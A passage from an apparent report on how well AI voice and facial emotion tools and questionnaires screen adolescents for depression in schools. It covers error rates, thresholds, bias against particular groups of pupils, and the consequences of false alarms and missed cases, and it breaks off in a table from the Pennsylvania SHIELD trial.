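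The PHQ-2 can screen for depression reasonably well with only two questions, one about low mood and one about loss of interest or pleasure. DynaMed's *2-Question Patient Health Questionnaire (PHQ-2) May Help Detect Major Depression in Adolescents* summarises a study of patients aged 13 to 17 in which it had a sensitivity of 74 per cent and a specificity of 75 per cent. Only 19 of those interviewed had major depression, so the sensitivity is imprecise. The positive predictive value was only 12 per cent, which shows that low base rates are a problem for questionnaires too.

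The next table applies each result to 1,000 pupils at a base rate of 10 per cent.

| Test | Found | Missed | Wrongly flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PHQ-A, study in the US review | 73 | 27 | 54 | 57% |
| PHQ-A, Kathmandu, ages 12–14 | 93 | 7 | 180 | 34% |
| PHQ-9, Pennsylvania | 89 | 11 | 243 | 27% |
| PHQ-A, Kathmandu, ages 15–19 | 89 | 11 | 270 | 25% |
| PHQ-2, two questions | 74 | 26 | 225 | 25% |
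| Kintsugi voice tool, adults | 71 | 29 | 239 | 23% |

On these figures, the voice tool does about as well as two questions that a pupil can answer in a few seconds. The comparison is also kind to the tool. The questionnaire studies used diagnostic interviews as the reference standard, while the Kintsugi study used the questionnaire that the tool had learned to predict. *Prevalence Estimation Using a Depression Screening Tool* cites a meta-analysis in which the PHQ-9, at a cut-off of 10, had a sensitivity and specificity of 85 per cent against interviews. Suppose a person's voice reflects the PHQ-9 score and carries no further information about depression. Judged against interviews, the voice tool's sensitivity would then be

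0.85 × 0.713 + 0.15 × 0.265 = 0.65

and, by the same reasoning, its specificity would be 67 per cent. It would find 65 of the 100 pupils with depression and wrongly flag 299 others, so 18 per cent of its flags would be right. If voices do carry extra information, the result would be better, and a test against interviews could show it.

The questionnaires' accuracy figures are probably too high as well. Few of the studies that Viswanathan and colleagues reviewed set their cut-off in advance, and Luitel and colleagues recruited some participants from a psychiatric unit. In *A systematic review and meta-analysis of diagnostic test accuracy*, Niyibizi, Jansen and colleagues (2026) judged 77 of 128 studies of mental health screening tools in sub-Saharan Africa to be at high risk of bias in at least one respect. Questionnaires for anxiety may be even less accurate. In Kathmandu, the best cut-off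 on a seven-item anxiety scale had a sensitivity of about 70 per cent and a specificity of 67 to 71 per cent.

Some young people who are wrongly flagged do have a problem that deserves attention. Viswanathan and colleagues expect that some who screen positive without major depression will have a milder, longer-lasting depression or another condition with similar symptoms. In the Kintsugi study, people whom the tool wrongly flagged had an average PHQ-9 score of 6.1, so many reported at least mild symptoms. Those it missed averaged 14.2, well above the cut-off of 10, so not all of them were borderline cases.

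### Adding a questionnaire after the flag

A school could reduce false alarms by giving a questionnaire to the pupils the voice tool flags and following up only those who also screen positive on the questionnaire. We assume that the questionnaire has a sensitivity and specificity of 80 per cent. Stockings, Degenhardt and colleagues (2015) found similar averages, of 80 and 78 per cent, across four widely used scales in *Symptom screening scales for detecting major depressive disorder in children and adolescents*.

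The voice tool flags 71 pupils with depression and 239 without it, and only these pupils are given the questionnaire. The questionnaire then flags 57 of the 71 and 48 of the 239. About 54 per cent of the pupils flagged by both have depression, more than double the share after the voice tool alone. But the two stages find only 57 of the 100 pupils with depression, because the voice tool misses 29 and the questionnaire misses another 14.

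If the school skipped the voice tool and gave everyone the questionnaire, it would find 80 pupils with depression and wrongly flag 180. Using the voice tool first therefore prevents 132 false alarms and spares 690 pupils a short questionnaire, but misses another 23 pupils with depression. If the school instead gave everyone both tests and followed up anyone who was positive on either, it would find 94 of the 100 pupils with depression but wrongly flag 371.

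All these figures rest on the assumption that the two tests' errors are independent. Among pupils without depression, for example, those whom the voice tool wrongly flags must be no more likely than the rest to score high on the questionnaire. This is doubtful, because a boy who has slept badly for a week may speak slowly and also report tiredness and poor concentration. If the questionnaire wrongly flagged 40 per cent of the voice tool's false positives instead of 20 per cent, 95 false alarms would remain and only 37 per cent of final flags would be right.

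Among pupils with depression, however, shared errors can increase the number the school finds. Suppose the 20 pupils whom the questionnaire misses are all among the 29 whom the voice tool misses, perhaps because they hide their distress well. The questionnaire then identifies every pupil with depression whom the voice tool flagged, and the school finds 71 pupils instead of 57. It cannot find more than 71, because only pupils flagged by the voice tool take the questionnaire. Shared errors are especially likely when developers have trained the voice tool on questionnaire scores, so a school would need a trial of the two tests together to know their combined accuracy.

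### Testing the same pupils again

Frequent testing gives a healthy pupil more chances to be wrongly flagged. If errors are independent from one test to the next, the chance of at least one false alarm in k tests is

1 − Sp^k

If errors on repeated tests are independent, a test with a specificity of 73.5 per cent would wrongly flag 27 per cent of pupils without depression after one test, 60 per cent at least once after three and 95 per cent after ten. A school that tested 1,000 pupils once a term for three terms would flag 98 of the 100 with depression at least once, but also 543 of the 900 without it. Only 15 per cent of the flagged pupils would have depression.

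Continuous monitoring needs a far higher specificity. Suppose a corridor camera, like those that the Anhui company sells, gave each pupil one result a day and correctly cleared 99 per cent of pupils without depression each day. Over a school year of 190 days, it would flag 85 per cent of those pupils at least once. With a specificity of 99.9 per cent, it would still flag 17 per cent, or about 156 of the 900. These specificities are invented, since no accuracy figures for the camera system are available.

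A school could instead reduce errors by testing pupils three times and following up only those flagged at least twice. If errors were independent across tests, the voice tool would find 80 of the 100 pupils with depression and wrongly flag 156 others, which is better on both counts than a single test.

Errors are unlikely to be independent, because a pupil's habitual way of speaking stays the same. If every error came from such habits, each of the three tests would wrongly flag the same 239 pupils, and the two-out-of-three rule would not reduce errors. Real results would probably fall between these extremes. Developers could measure this by testing the same pupils several times, and publish how often the results agree.

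### Choosing the threshold

Mazur and colleagues note that users can move the threshold to suit the setting, trading missed cases against false alarms, but they do not report results at other thresholds. A simple model gives a rough idea of the choices. It assumes that the scores of pupils with and without depression follow two normal distributions with the same spread, positioned to match the published sensitivity and specificity. At a base rate of 10 per cent, it gives:

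| Threshold | Found | Missed | Wrongly flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 90 | 10 | 483 | 16% |
| As in the study | 71 | 29 | 239 | 23% |
| High | 46 | 54 | 90 | 34% |
| Very high | 32 | 68 | 45 | 42% |

A simpler alternative to the two-stage programme is to give every pupil only the questionnaire, with a higher cut-off. If the school raised the cut-off until the questionnaire found 57 of the 100 pupils with depression, it would wrongly flag about 60 others. The two-stage programme finds the same number and wrongly flags 48, so adding the voice tool would prevent only about 12 false alarms per 1,000 pupils.

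The best threshold depends on how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm, so no threshold is best for every school. Minimising total errors is a poor rule when most pupils are well. In the example, the voice tool makes 268 errors, while a program that flagged nobody would make only 100 but would miss every pupil with depression.

Suppose instead that a miss is w times as bad as a false alarm. It is then worth following up any pupil whose chance of having depression is greater than

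1 ÷ (1 + w)

If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, for example, the school should follow up every pupil with more than a 10 per cent chance of having the condition. At the study's threshold, using the voice tool is better than flagging nobody only if a miss is more than about 3 times as bad as a false alarm. If a miss is more than about 23 times as bad, the school would do better to assess everyone. These figures exclude the cost of the tool and treat all misses as equally serious, although missing a pupil who is suicidal is much worse than missing one with mild symptoms.

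The health professionals responsible for following up flags should decide how many missed pupils are acceptable, after consulting pupils and parents. A vendor can report how many errors to expect at each threshold, but it has no special authority to make that decision. The health professionals should set the threshold before screening starts and check it on local pupils, since the right threshold can differ even between younger and older adolescents in the same city.

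Staff time will limit which threshold a school can choose. At the study's threshold, the system would flag 310 of the school's pupils. Diagnostic interviews of one to two hours each would occupy one person full-time for about 8 to 16 weeks. A school with time for only 80 interviews could use the very high threshold, but it would then miss about two-thirds of its pupils with depression, and it should tell parents this.

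## Which young people are most likely to be misread?

The young people most likely to be misread are those whose faces, voices or words differ from the ones a model learned from. Researchers have measured such differences in autistic people, some ethnic minorities, and speakers of other languages and dialects. Most of the measurements come from adults or young children and concern emotion recognition, so they give only a rough idea of the errors a depression screen would make in a secondary school.

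### How a good average can hide a bad result

Suppose a school screens 1,000 pupils with a voice tool that has the published accuracy of Kintsugi's. Of these pupils, 100 are speaking a second language, and a tenth of each group has depression. The second-language speakers pause more, which raises all their scores by half a standard deviation, whether or not they are depressed. The school uses one threshold for everyone. If the scores follow normal distributions, the results are:

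| Group | Sensitivity | Specificity | Wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 900 first-language speakers | 71% | 74% | 215 of 810 |
| 100 second-language speakers | 86% | 55% | 40 of 90 |
| All 1,000 pupils | 73% | 72% | 255 of 900 |

A vendor could truthfully report a specificity of 72 per cent, even though the tool would wrongly flag 45 per cent of the second-language speakers who are well. Calculating the AUROC separately for each group would not reveal the problem either, because adding the same amount to every score in a group leaves the order of the scores unchanged. Both AUROCs would be about 0.80.

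If the group's scores were half a standard deviation too low instead, the tool would find 53 per cent of the group's members with depression, but its sensitivity for the whole school would fall only from 71 to 69 per cent.

A group can also be harder to classify because depression changes its members' voices less. In this example, the average scores of pupils with and without depression are about 1.2 standard deviations apart. If the gap were only 0.5 in one group, the tool would find 45 per cent of that group's pupils with depression at the usual specificity, and no change of threshold could raise that share to its usual level without lowering specificity.

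Real systems have this problem too. *A Fair and Transparent Framework for Speech-Based Depression Detection* (2026) describes a model that was 82 per cent accurate on an extended version of the DAIC-WOZ interviews. Even its best systems worked better for some groups than others, such as younger and middle-aged men.

### Younger and older adolescents

Developers train most facial emotion software on adults. Hallmen, Kampa and André (2026), in *Whose Face Is It Anyway?*, tested five such models on photographs of children. On 533 pictures of 10- to 17-year-olds, the models correctly identified the emotion 48 to 69 per cent of the time.

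That does not prove that adolescents are harder to read than adults. The same models scored 44 to 68 per cent on a standard set of mostly adult photographs taken in less controlled conditions, and Hallmen and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison does not isolate the effect of age.

All five models tended to label open mouths as surprise. In photographs of children aged 2 to 8, average accuracy was 69 per cent when the mouth was closed and 46 per cent when it was open. Pupils who read a fable aloud open their mouths constantly. On one set of videos of children reacting spontaneously, the models scored 30 to 42 per cent, while answering "happy" every time would have scored 34. In the 10-to-17 group, looking away from the camera also lowered accuracy by about 6 percentage points, which matters if shy or unhappy pupils look away more.

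Children may be harder to read partly because of how they express emotions. *Bridging the gap in FER* (2025), a study of age bias in facial emotion software, found that its baseline model confused fear with surprise more often in younger people. The study suggests that children, who have trouble telling these expressions apart, may also produce them differently.

The Jiangsu and AdoDAS models were trained on adolescents, so training on adults is less of a concern. But a sample aged 10 to 18 spans puberty, when a boy's voice drops by about an octave and may crack, which widens its measured pitch range. In the Dutch TRAILS study, more anxious boys tended to have a narrower range, so a model that relied on this could overlook an anxious boy whose voice was breaking. The Jiangsu voice study combines its results for boys aged 12 to 18, so they can't show whether its models worked equally well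 before, during and after the voice change.

### Autistic young people

In *Automated recognition of spontaneous facial expression in individuals with autism spectrum disorder* (2020), Bangerter, Chatterjee and colleagues showed three funny video clips to 124 autistic people and 41 others. Half the autistic participants were 13 or younger, though the oldest was 54. Software measured how much each participant's cheeks and the corners of their mouth rose.

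On average, the autistic participants smiled slightly less, but they varied a great deal. The researchers sorted them into 89 who responded less than the comparison group and 35 who responded more. Because they used the smile measurements to do the sorting, the subgroups were bound to differ somewhat. Even so, a single correction for autism would make little sense if some autistic people smile less than their peers and others smile more.

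Bangerter and colleagues stress that people who smile less may still feel positive emotions. The Chongqing study also filmed adolescents watching humorous videos. If a model learns from such recordings that depressed adolescents smile less, it could flag an autistic boy as depressed because he did not smile, even though he found the videos funny.

Keating, Sowden-Carvalho and colleagues (2026), in *Mismatching Expressions*, used motion capture to compare posed expressions in 25 autistic and 26 non-autistic adults. They mapped every recording onto the same digital face to reduce the influence of face shape. The autistic participants used the mouth more and the eyebrows less to show anger. Their smiles were smaller and did not reach the eyes. They also tended to raise the upper lip more when posing sadness.

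Some of the differences were related to alexithymia, difficulty identifying and describing one's own feelings, which is common among autistic people. Participants with higher levels of alexithymia made angry and happy faces that were harder to tell apart. Alexithymia could also make questionnaires less reliable as a reference standard, because pupils who struggle to name a feeling may struggle to report it.

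Neither study tested a depression screen, so neither provides a rate of false positives or false negatives for autistic adolescents.

### Ethnic minorities

In 2018, Lauren Rhue tested two commercial products, Face++ and Microsoft's Face API, on photographs of professional basketball players. Both rated Black players' emotions as more negative than White players'. Face++ rated Black players as angrier even when they smiled as much as White players, according to the summary in *Whose Risks Count?* (2026).

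Those products are now old, but *Auditing Facial Emotion Recognition Datasets for Posed Expressions and Racial Bias* (Khan and Stinson, 2025) found a similar pattern in two research models. Among the faces that the models classified as angry, sad, contemptuous or disgusted, 23 per cent of those that observers had labelled as White were smiling, compared with 33 per cent of those labelled as Black, 36 per cent of those labelled as East Asian and 38 per cent of those labelled as Southeast Asian. Another 33 per cent of the White faces and 51 per cent of the Black faces in this set were neutral.

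These percentages depend partly on how often each group was smiling, so they are not the chance that the software will misread a given smile. They also come from a general collection of photographs rather than one of adolescents.

Hallmen and colleagues found no gap between Black and White children, whose expressions the five models identified correctly 60 and 61 per cent of the time. Accuracy was lower for South Asian children, at 53 per cent, but there were only ten of them. All these children were aged 2 to 8.

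The two audits do not necessarily conflict, because all mistakes are weighted equally in an accuracy score. A model could classify 60 per cent of faces correctly in both groups and still mistake neutral faces for angry ones more often in one group. Being misread as angry may have worse consequences for a pupil than being misread as surprised, so audits should report each kind of mistake separately.

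### How biased ratings get into the software

People also misread faces. NC State's *Future teachers more likely to view Black children as angry* (2020) describes a study in which prospective teachers were more likely to wrongly see Black children as angry. Those with more racial bias were also somewhat more likely to give White children the benefit of the doubt.

*Masking our emotions*, a study of how people judge faces with and without medical masks, found the opposite for adult actors. Its participants mistakenly saw anger more often in White faces. The results may differ because these participants were not prospective teachers and the actors made textbook expressions. Neither study measured the accuracy of any software.

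Human bias can enter software through the labels used to train it. Suppose annotators mistakenly label 10 per cent of neutral White faces and 20 per cent of neutral Black faces as angry. A model that reproduces their labels perfectly will make the same mistakes. If the same annotators also labelled the test photographs in the same way, the model will appear 100 per cent accurate for both groups.

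Khan and Stinson wanted to check two popular training datasets for biased labels, but only 4 per cent of the images they sampled showed people with the darkest skin, which was too few to do so.

Researchers can measure labelling errors when they know what the person felt. *Automatic Classifiers Underdetect Emotions Expressed by Men* (2026) used 1,001 written descriptions of events that the writers had linked to an emotion. Annotators who saw the text without the emotion word chose the wrong emotion 27.8 per cent of the time for men's descriptions and 23.6 per cent of the time for women's.

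A listener's age and a speaker's accent can affect how the listener judges a voice. *Toward Fair Speech Technologies* (2026), a survey of bias in speech software, cites evidence that older listeners are worse at recognising anger and sadness. It also cites a study in which listeners' implicit bias affected how clear they found foreign-accented speech. Both effects could distort the labels when adults rate recordings of teenagers from other backgrounds.

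Models trained on pupils' own questionnaire answers avoid biased annotators, but they may miss more pupils in groups that tend to under-report their symptoms.

### Other languages and dialects

Dorn, Chance and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger*, tested emotion software on tweets from Los Angeles. Some tweets had many features of African American Vernacular English, a dialect with its own consistent grammar, and others had few or none. Among tweets that were not angry, SpanEmo, a widely used model, wrongly detected anger in 25 per cent of those in General American English and 60 per cent of those in the dialect.

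For the dialect tweets, the researchers used only the judgements of three African American annotators who speak the dialect. The panel was small, but its members were better placed than outsiders to recognise banter. The software and the outside annotators both reacted more strongly to features of the dialect that involve profanity.

These were written posts, but the best AdoDAS systems relied partly on transcripts of what children said, so a similar bias could affect speech screening. Transcription errors could make the bias worse. Dorn and colleagues cite research showing that Zoom's automatic captions are significantly less accurate for this dialect.

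Models that analyse the voice itself may not work in a new language. In *Validating Computational Markers of Depressive Behavior*, Tao, Li and colleagues (2026) applied a method first validated on Italian speech to recordings of 52 Mandarin speakers aged 16 to 56, and it reached an F1 of up to 0.896. This is encouraging for the method, but a school needs to know whether a model already trained in one language works in another.

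Tao and colleagues cite mixed results from tests of that kind. Models predicted the severity of depression fairly consistently across German, Hungarian and Italian, but a model trained on English was 48.72 per cent accurate on Mandarin, no better than chance. This is probably because Mandarin uses pitch to distinguish words, so speakers have less freedom to flatten it, and a model trained on English may mistake ordinary changes of tone for signs of mood.

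None of these tests concerned adolescents specifically, or pupils who speak one language at home and another at school. The language of the recording could affect the result for these bilingual pupils.

### When distress is mainly physical

Depression can mainly cause physical symptoms, such as exhaustion or poor sleep. Campos-Castillo, Galinkala and colleagues (2026), in *Toward developing adolescent-centered machine learning methods to detect depression*, cite research showing that these symptoms are more common in depressed adolescents than in adults, and particularly pronounced among Latinos. They interviewed 43 Latino adolescents aged 13 to 17 in Milwaukee about how they and their friends show distress on social media.

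Most said they would not post about feeling sad or anxious. Some feared being mocked, and others did not want to worry their friends. Most were also reluctant to post about being exhausted or unable to sleep, but several girls aged 13 and 14 thought this was acceptable. One 14-year-old said many people would feel the same and want to talk about it, but fewer could relate to a particular sadness.

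The interviews suggest that a system based on emotional expression could miss a pupil who hides her sadness from an audience, which could include a school camera, or whose main symptoms are physical. For example, a girl who has slept four hours a night for a month may look neither sad nor frightened, so software that looks only for those emotions could miss her.

A model that predicts questionnaire scores might do better, for instance by detecting tiredness in her voice, but that depends on the questionnaire. The DASS-21 depression items cover mood, interest, initiative and self-worth, but not sleep, appetite or tiredness, while the PHQ-9 asks about all three. A model trained on the DASS-21 could therefore give no weight to the symptoms that trouble her most.

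Campos-Castillo and colleagues did not interview other ethnic groups or test any software, so their study can't show how much more often such a system would miss Latino adolescents. The participants came from one city, were mostly of Mexican origin and all chose to speak English. The study is useful because it identifies signs that developers might overlook, such as posting at three in the morning or suddenly replying in single words.

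### Speech, facial and motor differences

A pupil who stammers may pause and repeat sounds, and one with cerebral palsy may speak slowly because the muscles used for speech are hard to control. Both could resemble the slow, halting speech that voice models associate with depression. Facial palsy can stop one side of the mouth from rising in a smile, and tics add movements unrelated to mood. These are predictions based on how the software works, not measured error rates.

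Studies can also exclude pupils with disabilities unintentionally. The Jiangsu team excluded videos in which the face was partly hidden, and the Kintsugi team excluded people whose audio was unusable. If a disability makes a recording more likely to fail these checks, the published accuracy is a weaker guide to how well the system works for pupils who have that disability. Researchers could report how many people with each kind of disability they excluded, and why.

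### What the remedies cost

The obvious remedy is to train models on a wider range of young people. Hallmen and colleagues retrained only the last layer of each model, which turns facial measurements into emotion predictions, using photographs of adults and children. Accuracy rose by 13 to 28 percentage points on pictures of other children from the 10-to-17 collection. In a separate test on the younger children, most of the benefit came from training on the first 10 to 25 individuals.

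The improvement largely disappeared when the researchers trained on three collections of children's photographs and tested on a fourth. A developer might therefore have to collect new recordings for each population and camera set-up. For depression, the developer would also need a questionnaire or an interview for every pupil, which is harder to obtain than a label on a posed face.

Other methods make better use of existing data, for instance by giving under-represented groups more weight during training. *The Voice of Equity* (2026) tested several on speech models for detecting cognitive impairment and found that the effects depended on the type of model, so a developer would have to check that a method works in its own product.

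Checking is expensive for small groups. To estimate a sensitivity of about 70 per cent to within 10 percentage points, researchers need roughly

1.96² × 0.7 × 0.3 ÷ 0.1² ≈ 81

members of the group who have depression. At a base rate of 10 per cent, they would have to interview about 810 members to find them. If the group made up one pupil in fifty, that would mean recruiting from schools with about 40,000 pupils in total. Recruiting patients from clinics would be cheaper, but would bring back spectrum bias.

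Group-specific thresholds are simpler. In the example of the second-language speakers, raising their threshold by half a standard deviation would restore the same sensitivity and specificity as for everyone else. Questionnaires offer a precedent, since the Kathmandu study found different best cut-offs for younger and older adolescents. Thresholds based on age would be easy to apply because schools know how old their students are.

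Separate thresholds are harder to use for other groups. A school would need to record which pupils are autistic or belong to an ethnic minority and pass this sensitive information to the screening system. Many autistic pupils have no diagnosis, and some pupils belong to several groups. The school would also have to justify to parents why it followed up one pupil and not another with the same score.

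Thresholds also cannot make every measure equal. If a system has the same sensitivity and specificity for two groups, a larger share of its flags will be correct in the group where the condition is more common. A school could adjust the thresholds to make these shares equal, but the error rates would then differ, so it has to decide which inequality it can better justify.

A personal baseline compares each pupil's new recordings with their earlier ones, so the school does not have to assign pupils to groups. This could help a pupil with a stammer or a naturally still face. The Latino adolescents judged their friends in much the same way, by noticing that someone who normally wrote long messages had begun to send short ones.

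But a baseline recorded just before a task does not fully solve the problem. The software Bangerter and colleagues used already measured each face against its own resting state, and the autistic participants' responses still differed. Comparing a pupil's responses over several months might work better, but if the pupil was already depressed at the start, the baseline would include that distress. Adolescents' voices and faces also change quickly, so the school would have to keep recording every pupil, including the large majority who are well.

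## What happens to a young person after a false alarm or a miss?

A false alarm may lead only to a short talk with a counsellor. But in American schools that use software to scan pupils' writing, alerts have also led to an arrest, compulsory psychiatric assessments and the exposure of private information. A pupil the system misses can go without help if adults take the result to mean that all is well. Studies of emotion-recognition systems have mostly measured only accuracy, so the evidence on what happens after a flag comes from text-monitoring software and questionnaires. In a large trial in Pennsylvania high schools, a screening questionnaire doubled the odds that a student would start treatment, but the trial did not measure whether students felt better.

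### Two pupils in the same programme

A hypothetical school of 1,000 pupils records every pupil's voice each October to screen for depression, using a tool as accurate as Kintsugi's. Tom, 14, has a cold and has slept badly. The tool flags him, although he does not have depression. Anna, 15, has been depressed since the summer, but she speaks fluently to strangers and the tool does not flag her.

Once the school has chosen a threshold and decided who will see the results, the counsellor receives a list of about 310 names. She has to decide whom to see first and whether to check each flag before telling anyone else. If she talks to Tom for ten minutes and gives him a short questionnaire, she may learn about the cold and close the case that afternoon. If she sends the list to form teachers and parents, several adults will hear that a computer has linked Tom with depression before anyone has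 spoken to him.

Tom's parents then decide whether to agree to an assessment. If they do, a doctor decides whether to reassure him, see him again in a few weeks or start treatment. Most doctors would probably reassure him, but a rushed appointment on a bad day could lead to needless treatment. That has its own risks, since some antidepressants can increase suicidal thoughts and behaviour in young people. Finally, the school decides whether to delete the flag or keep it on his record.

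Nobody receives a list of the pupils the screening missed, such as Anna. Her English teacher has noticed that she no longer hands in work and must decide whether to refer her despite the result. Her parents, who have had a letter saying that the screening raised no concerns, must decide whether to book an appointment or wait. A doctor who sees her must decide how much weight to give the result. If they all wait, she will not be tested again until the school's next screening, the following October.

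### When schools act on alerts about pupils' writing

Thousands of American school districts use software such as Gaggle and Lightspeed Alert to look for signs that pupils might hurt themselves or others. The software mainly analyses text that pupils type on school accounts and devices, and it does not analyse faces, voices or bodily signals. Even so, its use in schools is the nearest field evidence on how schools respond to false alarms.

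Lurye (2025) reports in *Schools are using AI to spy on students* that Gaggle sent the school district in Lawrence, Kansas, more than 1,200 alerts in ten months. School officials judged almost two-thirds of them to be non-issues, including over 200 from homework. One student said Gaggle had flagged her for editing a friend's college essay that contained the words "mental health". The officials also say the software has detected dozens of imminent threats of suicide or violence. The district's figures cover only the alerts, so nobody knows how many students in danger the software missed.

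The Associated Press and *The Seattle Times* investigated another district, in Vancouver, Washington. Their story, which Value the Markets carried as *Schools use AI to monitor kids, hoping to prevent violence*, reports that nearly 2,200 students there were the subject of an alert within a year, about 10 per cent of enrolment. At the district's arts school, about a quarter of students were. One student there had to go to the principal's office because of a mildly violent scene in a short story. She was glad that the school was being safe but thought it "a bit much". A counsellor at another school in the district welcomed such meetings as a way to get to know students she had not met. For many wrongly flagged students, the harm is probably small.

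A false alarm had much more serious consequences for a 13-year-old in Tennessee. After friends teased her about her tan and called her Mexican, she joked in a school chat about killing Mexicans. Gaggle's software detected the message, and police arrested her the same morning. Her family alleges in a lawsuit that she was strip-searched and could not speak to her parents until the next day. Tennessee had just passed a law requiring schools to report any threat of mass violence to the police. Gaggle's chief executive told Lurye that the school had not used the product as intended and should have treated the joke as a "teachable moment".

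That alert concerned violence. A depression score based on someone's voice involves no threat or broken school rule, so it is much less likely to lead to an arrest or a punishment. But police can still become involved in a mental health crisis. In Polk County, Florida, nearly 500 Gaggle alerts over four years led to 72 cases of involuntary hospitalisation, under a state law that allows compulsory assessment of people who pose a risk to themselves or others. Some of those assessments may have saved lives, and Lurye does not report how many followed false alarms. But a lawyer who works on such cases says many children remember the experience as traumatic.

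Alerts can also expose private facts about a student. Newsday reports that at least six students in the Vancouver records were potentially outed to school officials after writing about being gay or transgender or about struggling with gender dysphoria. In Durham, North Carolina, an advocate said an alert about self-harm led to a student being outed to their family. The Vancouver district also accidentally gave reporters links to screenshots of flagged material, including accounts of suicide attempts. Anyone with a link could open them without a password, according to New West Record's *Takeaways from our investigation on AI-powered school surveillance*.

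A system that measures only pitch or facial movement would not reveal such secrets. The best AdoDAS systems could, because they used transcripts of what children said about their happiest and saddest memories. Any flag can also prompt a call home. EdSurge's *With Teens Comfortable Confiding in AI, Should Schools Embrace It* describes a Florida counsellor who received a "severe" alert at about 7 p.m., based on what a pupil had typed to an AI therapy platform, and spent the evening on the phone with the pupil's mother. Most parents would want that call, but if a pupil is distressed because of violence at home, calling a parent first could make things worse. The counsellor should therefore speak to the pupil first unless the danger is immediate.

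An official in Lawrence could read a flagged sentence and see that it came from homework, but a counsellor who has only a voice score has to talk to each flagged pupil.

Even with text, human review is not standard. O'Daffer and Bloss (2025), in *School-Based Online Surveillance of Youth*, examined the websites of 14 companies that monitor pupils online. Only six said they had a human review team. Two offered crisis response by their own staff, who could contact the police at their discretion. O'Daffer and Bloss found little research on whether the products work. Herold (2021), in *Privacy Group Cautions Schools on Technology That Flags Children at Risk*, had reported a similar gap.

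A pupil can stay flagged after the problem has passed. Schools in Guangzhou's Tianhe district assign a member of staff to each pupil in a "warning database", according to Tianhe District Government's *关于《关于检查天河区实施&lt;广州市中小学生心理健康促进条例&gt;情况的报告》审议意见研究处理情况的报告*. This is not an emotion-recognition programme, and pupils in trouble need individual follow-up. But a pupil like Tom should be able to leave such a database once a counsellor has cleared him. Otherwise, next year's teachers may mistake an ordinary bad mood for a relapse.

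False alarms may also damage trust. *Orwell's Classroom*, by the campaign group S.T.O.P., argues that mental health surveillance makes students censor themselves and isolates them from teachers. This is an advocate's claim, but it fits the interviews in which adolescents admitted filling in depression screens inaccurately because they feared others would find out. If Tom's flag reaches his parents before he can explain, he may tell the counsellor next year that he is fine when he isn't, so the false alarm could cause a later miss.

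### Can a label make mild distress worse?

In 2023, the psychologists Lucy Foulkes and Jack Andrews proposed the prevalence inflation hypothesis, which holds that efforts to raise awareness of mental health may contribute to a rise in reported problems. They suggested that these efforts lead some people to recognise and report symptoms they would previously have kept to themselves, which is usually good. Others may start to interpret mild distress as a symptom of a disorder, which Foulkes and Andrews call overinterpretation.

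Their hypothesis concerns public awareness, but a flag could have a similar effect on one person. After hearing that he may be depressed, Tom might treat each bad night as a symptom. He might also stop playing football to protect himself and lose something that had kept his spirits up.

The evidence for the hypothesis is indirect. The psychologists Andrews and Foulkes (2026) explain in *Clarifying the evidence and our position on universal school‐based mental health interventions* that they drew on experiments, interviews, intervention trials and research on psychological debriefing, in which people discuss a traumatic event soon afterwards. They say none of it confirms the hypothesis.

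Their reply also discusses school programmes that teach all pupils techniques from therapy. In their team's review of group programmes based on mindfulness or cognitive behavioural therapy, about 9 per cent of interventions had at least one negative effect. Among high-quality studies, the figure was 33 per cent. Some of these results could be chance. If a programme has no real effect and a trial tests ten independent outcomes at the usual 5 per cent threshold, the chance of at least one statistically significant negative result is

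1 − 0.975¹⁰ = 0.22

or 22 per cent. A negative result may also mean that pupils have become more willing to report distress. Andrews and Foulkes raise this possibility themselves, and they do not use the school programmes' results to argue for prevalence inflation.

Their critics, Bonell and colleagues, point out that much of the evidence of harm comes from pupils whose mental health was already worse. This fits poorly with overinterpretation, which should mainly affect people with mild distress. *Is the self-reporting of mental health problems sensitive to public stigma* compared trends across English regions between 2009 and 2019 and found no support for a related theory, that falling stigma explained the rise in self-reported mental disorders. But the study covered adults, and stigma affects whether people disclose a problem more than whether they mistake ordinary sadness for one.

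None of this research measures how often a flag harms a healthy teenager. Schools could find out by comparing pupils just above the threshold with those just below it. The two groups would have almost the same scores, but staff would contact only the first. If the first group reported more symptoms than the second a year later, the flag and what followed it would probably have done harm on balance, whereas fewer symptoms would probably mean the follow-up had helped.

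Until someone does such a study, a counsellor can reduce the risk by choosing her words carefully. She could tell Tom that she is talking to many pupils and ask how he has been sleeping, without mentioning depression. She should still answer honestly if he asks why she chose him.

### When the software misses someone

The harm of a miss depends on what would have happened without screening. If nobody would have noticed Anna's depression anyway, the programme has failed to help her but has not made her worse off. She is worse off if her teacher or parents would have acted but don't because of the result.

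Suppose her English teacher thinks there is an even chance that Anna is depressed. A negative result multiplies the odds by (1 − sensitivity) ÷ specificity, which for the voice tool is

0.287 ÷ 0.735 = 0.39

The chance that she has depression therefore falls from 50 to about 28 per cent. That is still almost three times the rate in the whole school, so the teacher should refer her.

There is little direct evidence of false reassurance. Paediatricians may know to discount a negative result, but parents and head teachers may be less cautious. According to the trade magazine District Administration, one benefit of text monitoring is that it can reassure parents and educators that school leaders are taking action. A parent may reasonably find this comforting, but the software may still have missed their own child. A school's letter to parents should state how many pupils with depression the tool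 is likely to miss.

Screening could also replace teachers' own observation. Suppose that teachers would notice 30 of the 100 pupils with depression (an invented figure), and that the voice tool is as likely to miss these pupils as any others. The tool finds 71 of the 100. If teachers keep referring pupils who worry them, the school finds about 80. If they leave the job to the software, the school misses the nine or so whom only a teacher would have noticed. That number will be larger where teachers are good at spotting what the tool misses, such as a sudden drop in the quality of a pupil's work.

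A delay can matter because mental disorders tend to become harder to treat the longer they go untreated, according to research cited in *Physician Preferences for Universal Routine Depression Screening for Adolescents in Primary Care*. The same article reports that only half of adolescents with major depression are diagnosed before adulthood. The usual alternative to screening therefore misses many cases too.

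### What happened when Pennsylvania schools screened everyone

The SHIELD trial tested whether screening all students with a questionnaire leads more of them to treatment. *Screening in High Schools to Identify, Evaluate, and Lower Depression Among Adolescents* (Sekhar, Schaefer and colleagues, 2021) analysed 12,909 students at 14 public high schools in Pennsylvania. At each school, a randomly chosen pair of the four year groups took the PHQ-9, which a typical student finished in 71 seconds. In the other two year groups, staff referred students whose behaviour worried them, as usual.

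Students counted as identified if they scored above 10, reported any thoughts of death or self-harm, or behaved in a way that led staff to refer them for depression. A team of school staff and mental health workers then considered whether each student needed further help. Students counted as starting treatment if they took part in at least one service that the team recommended. The results per 1,000 students were:

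| Outcome | Screening everyone | Usual referral |
|---|---|---|
| Identified | 159 | 31 |
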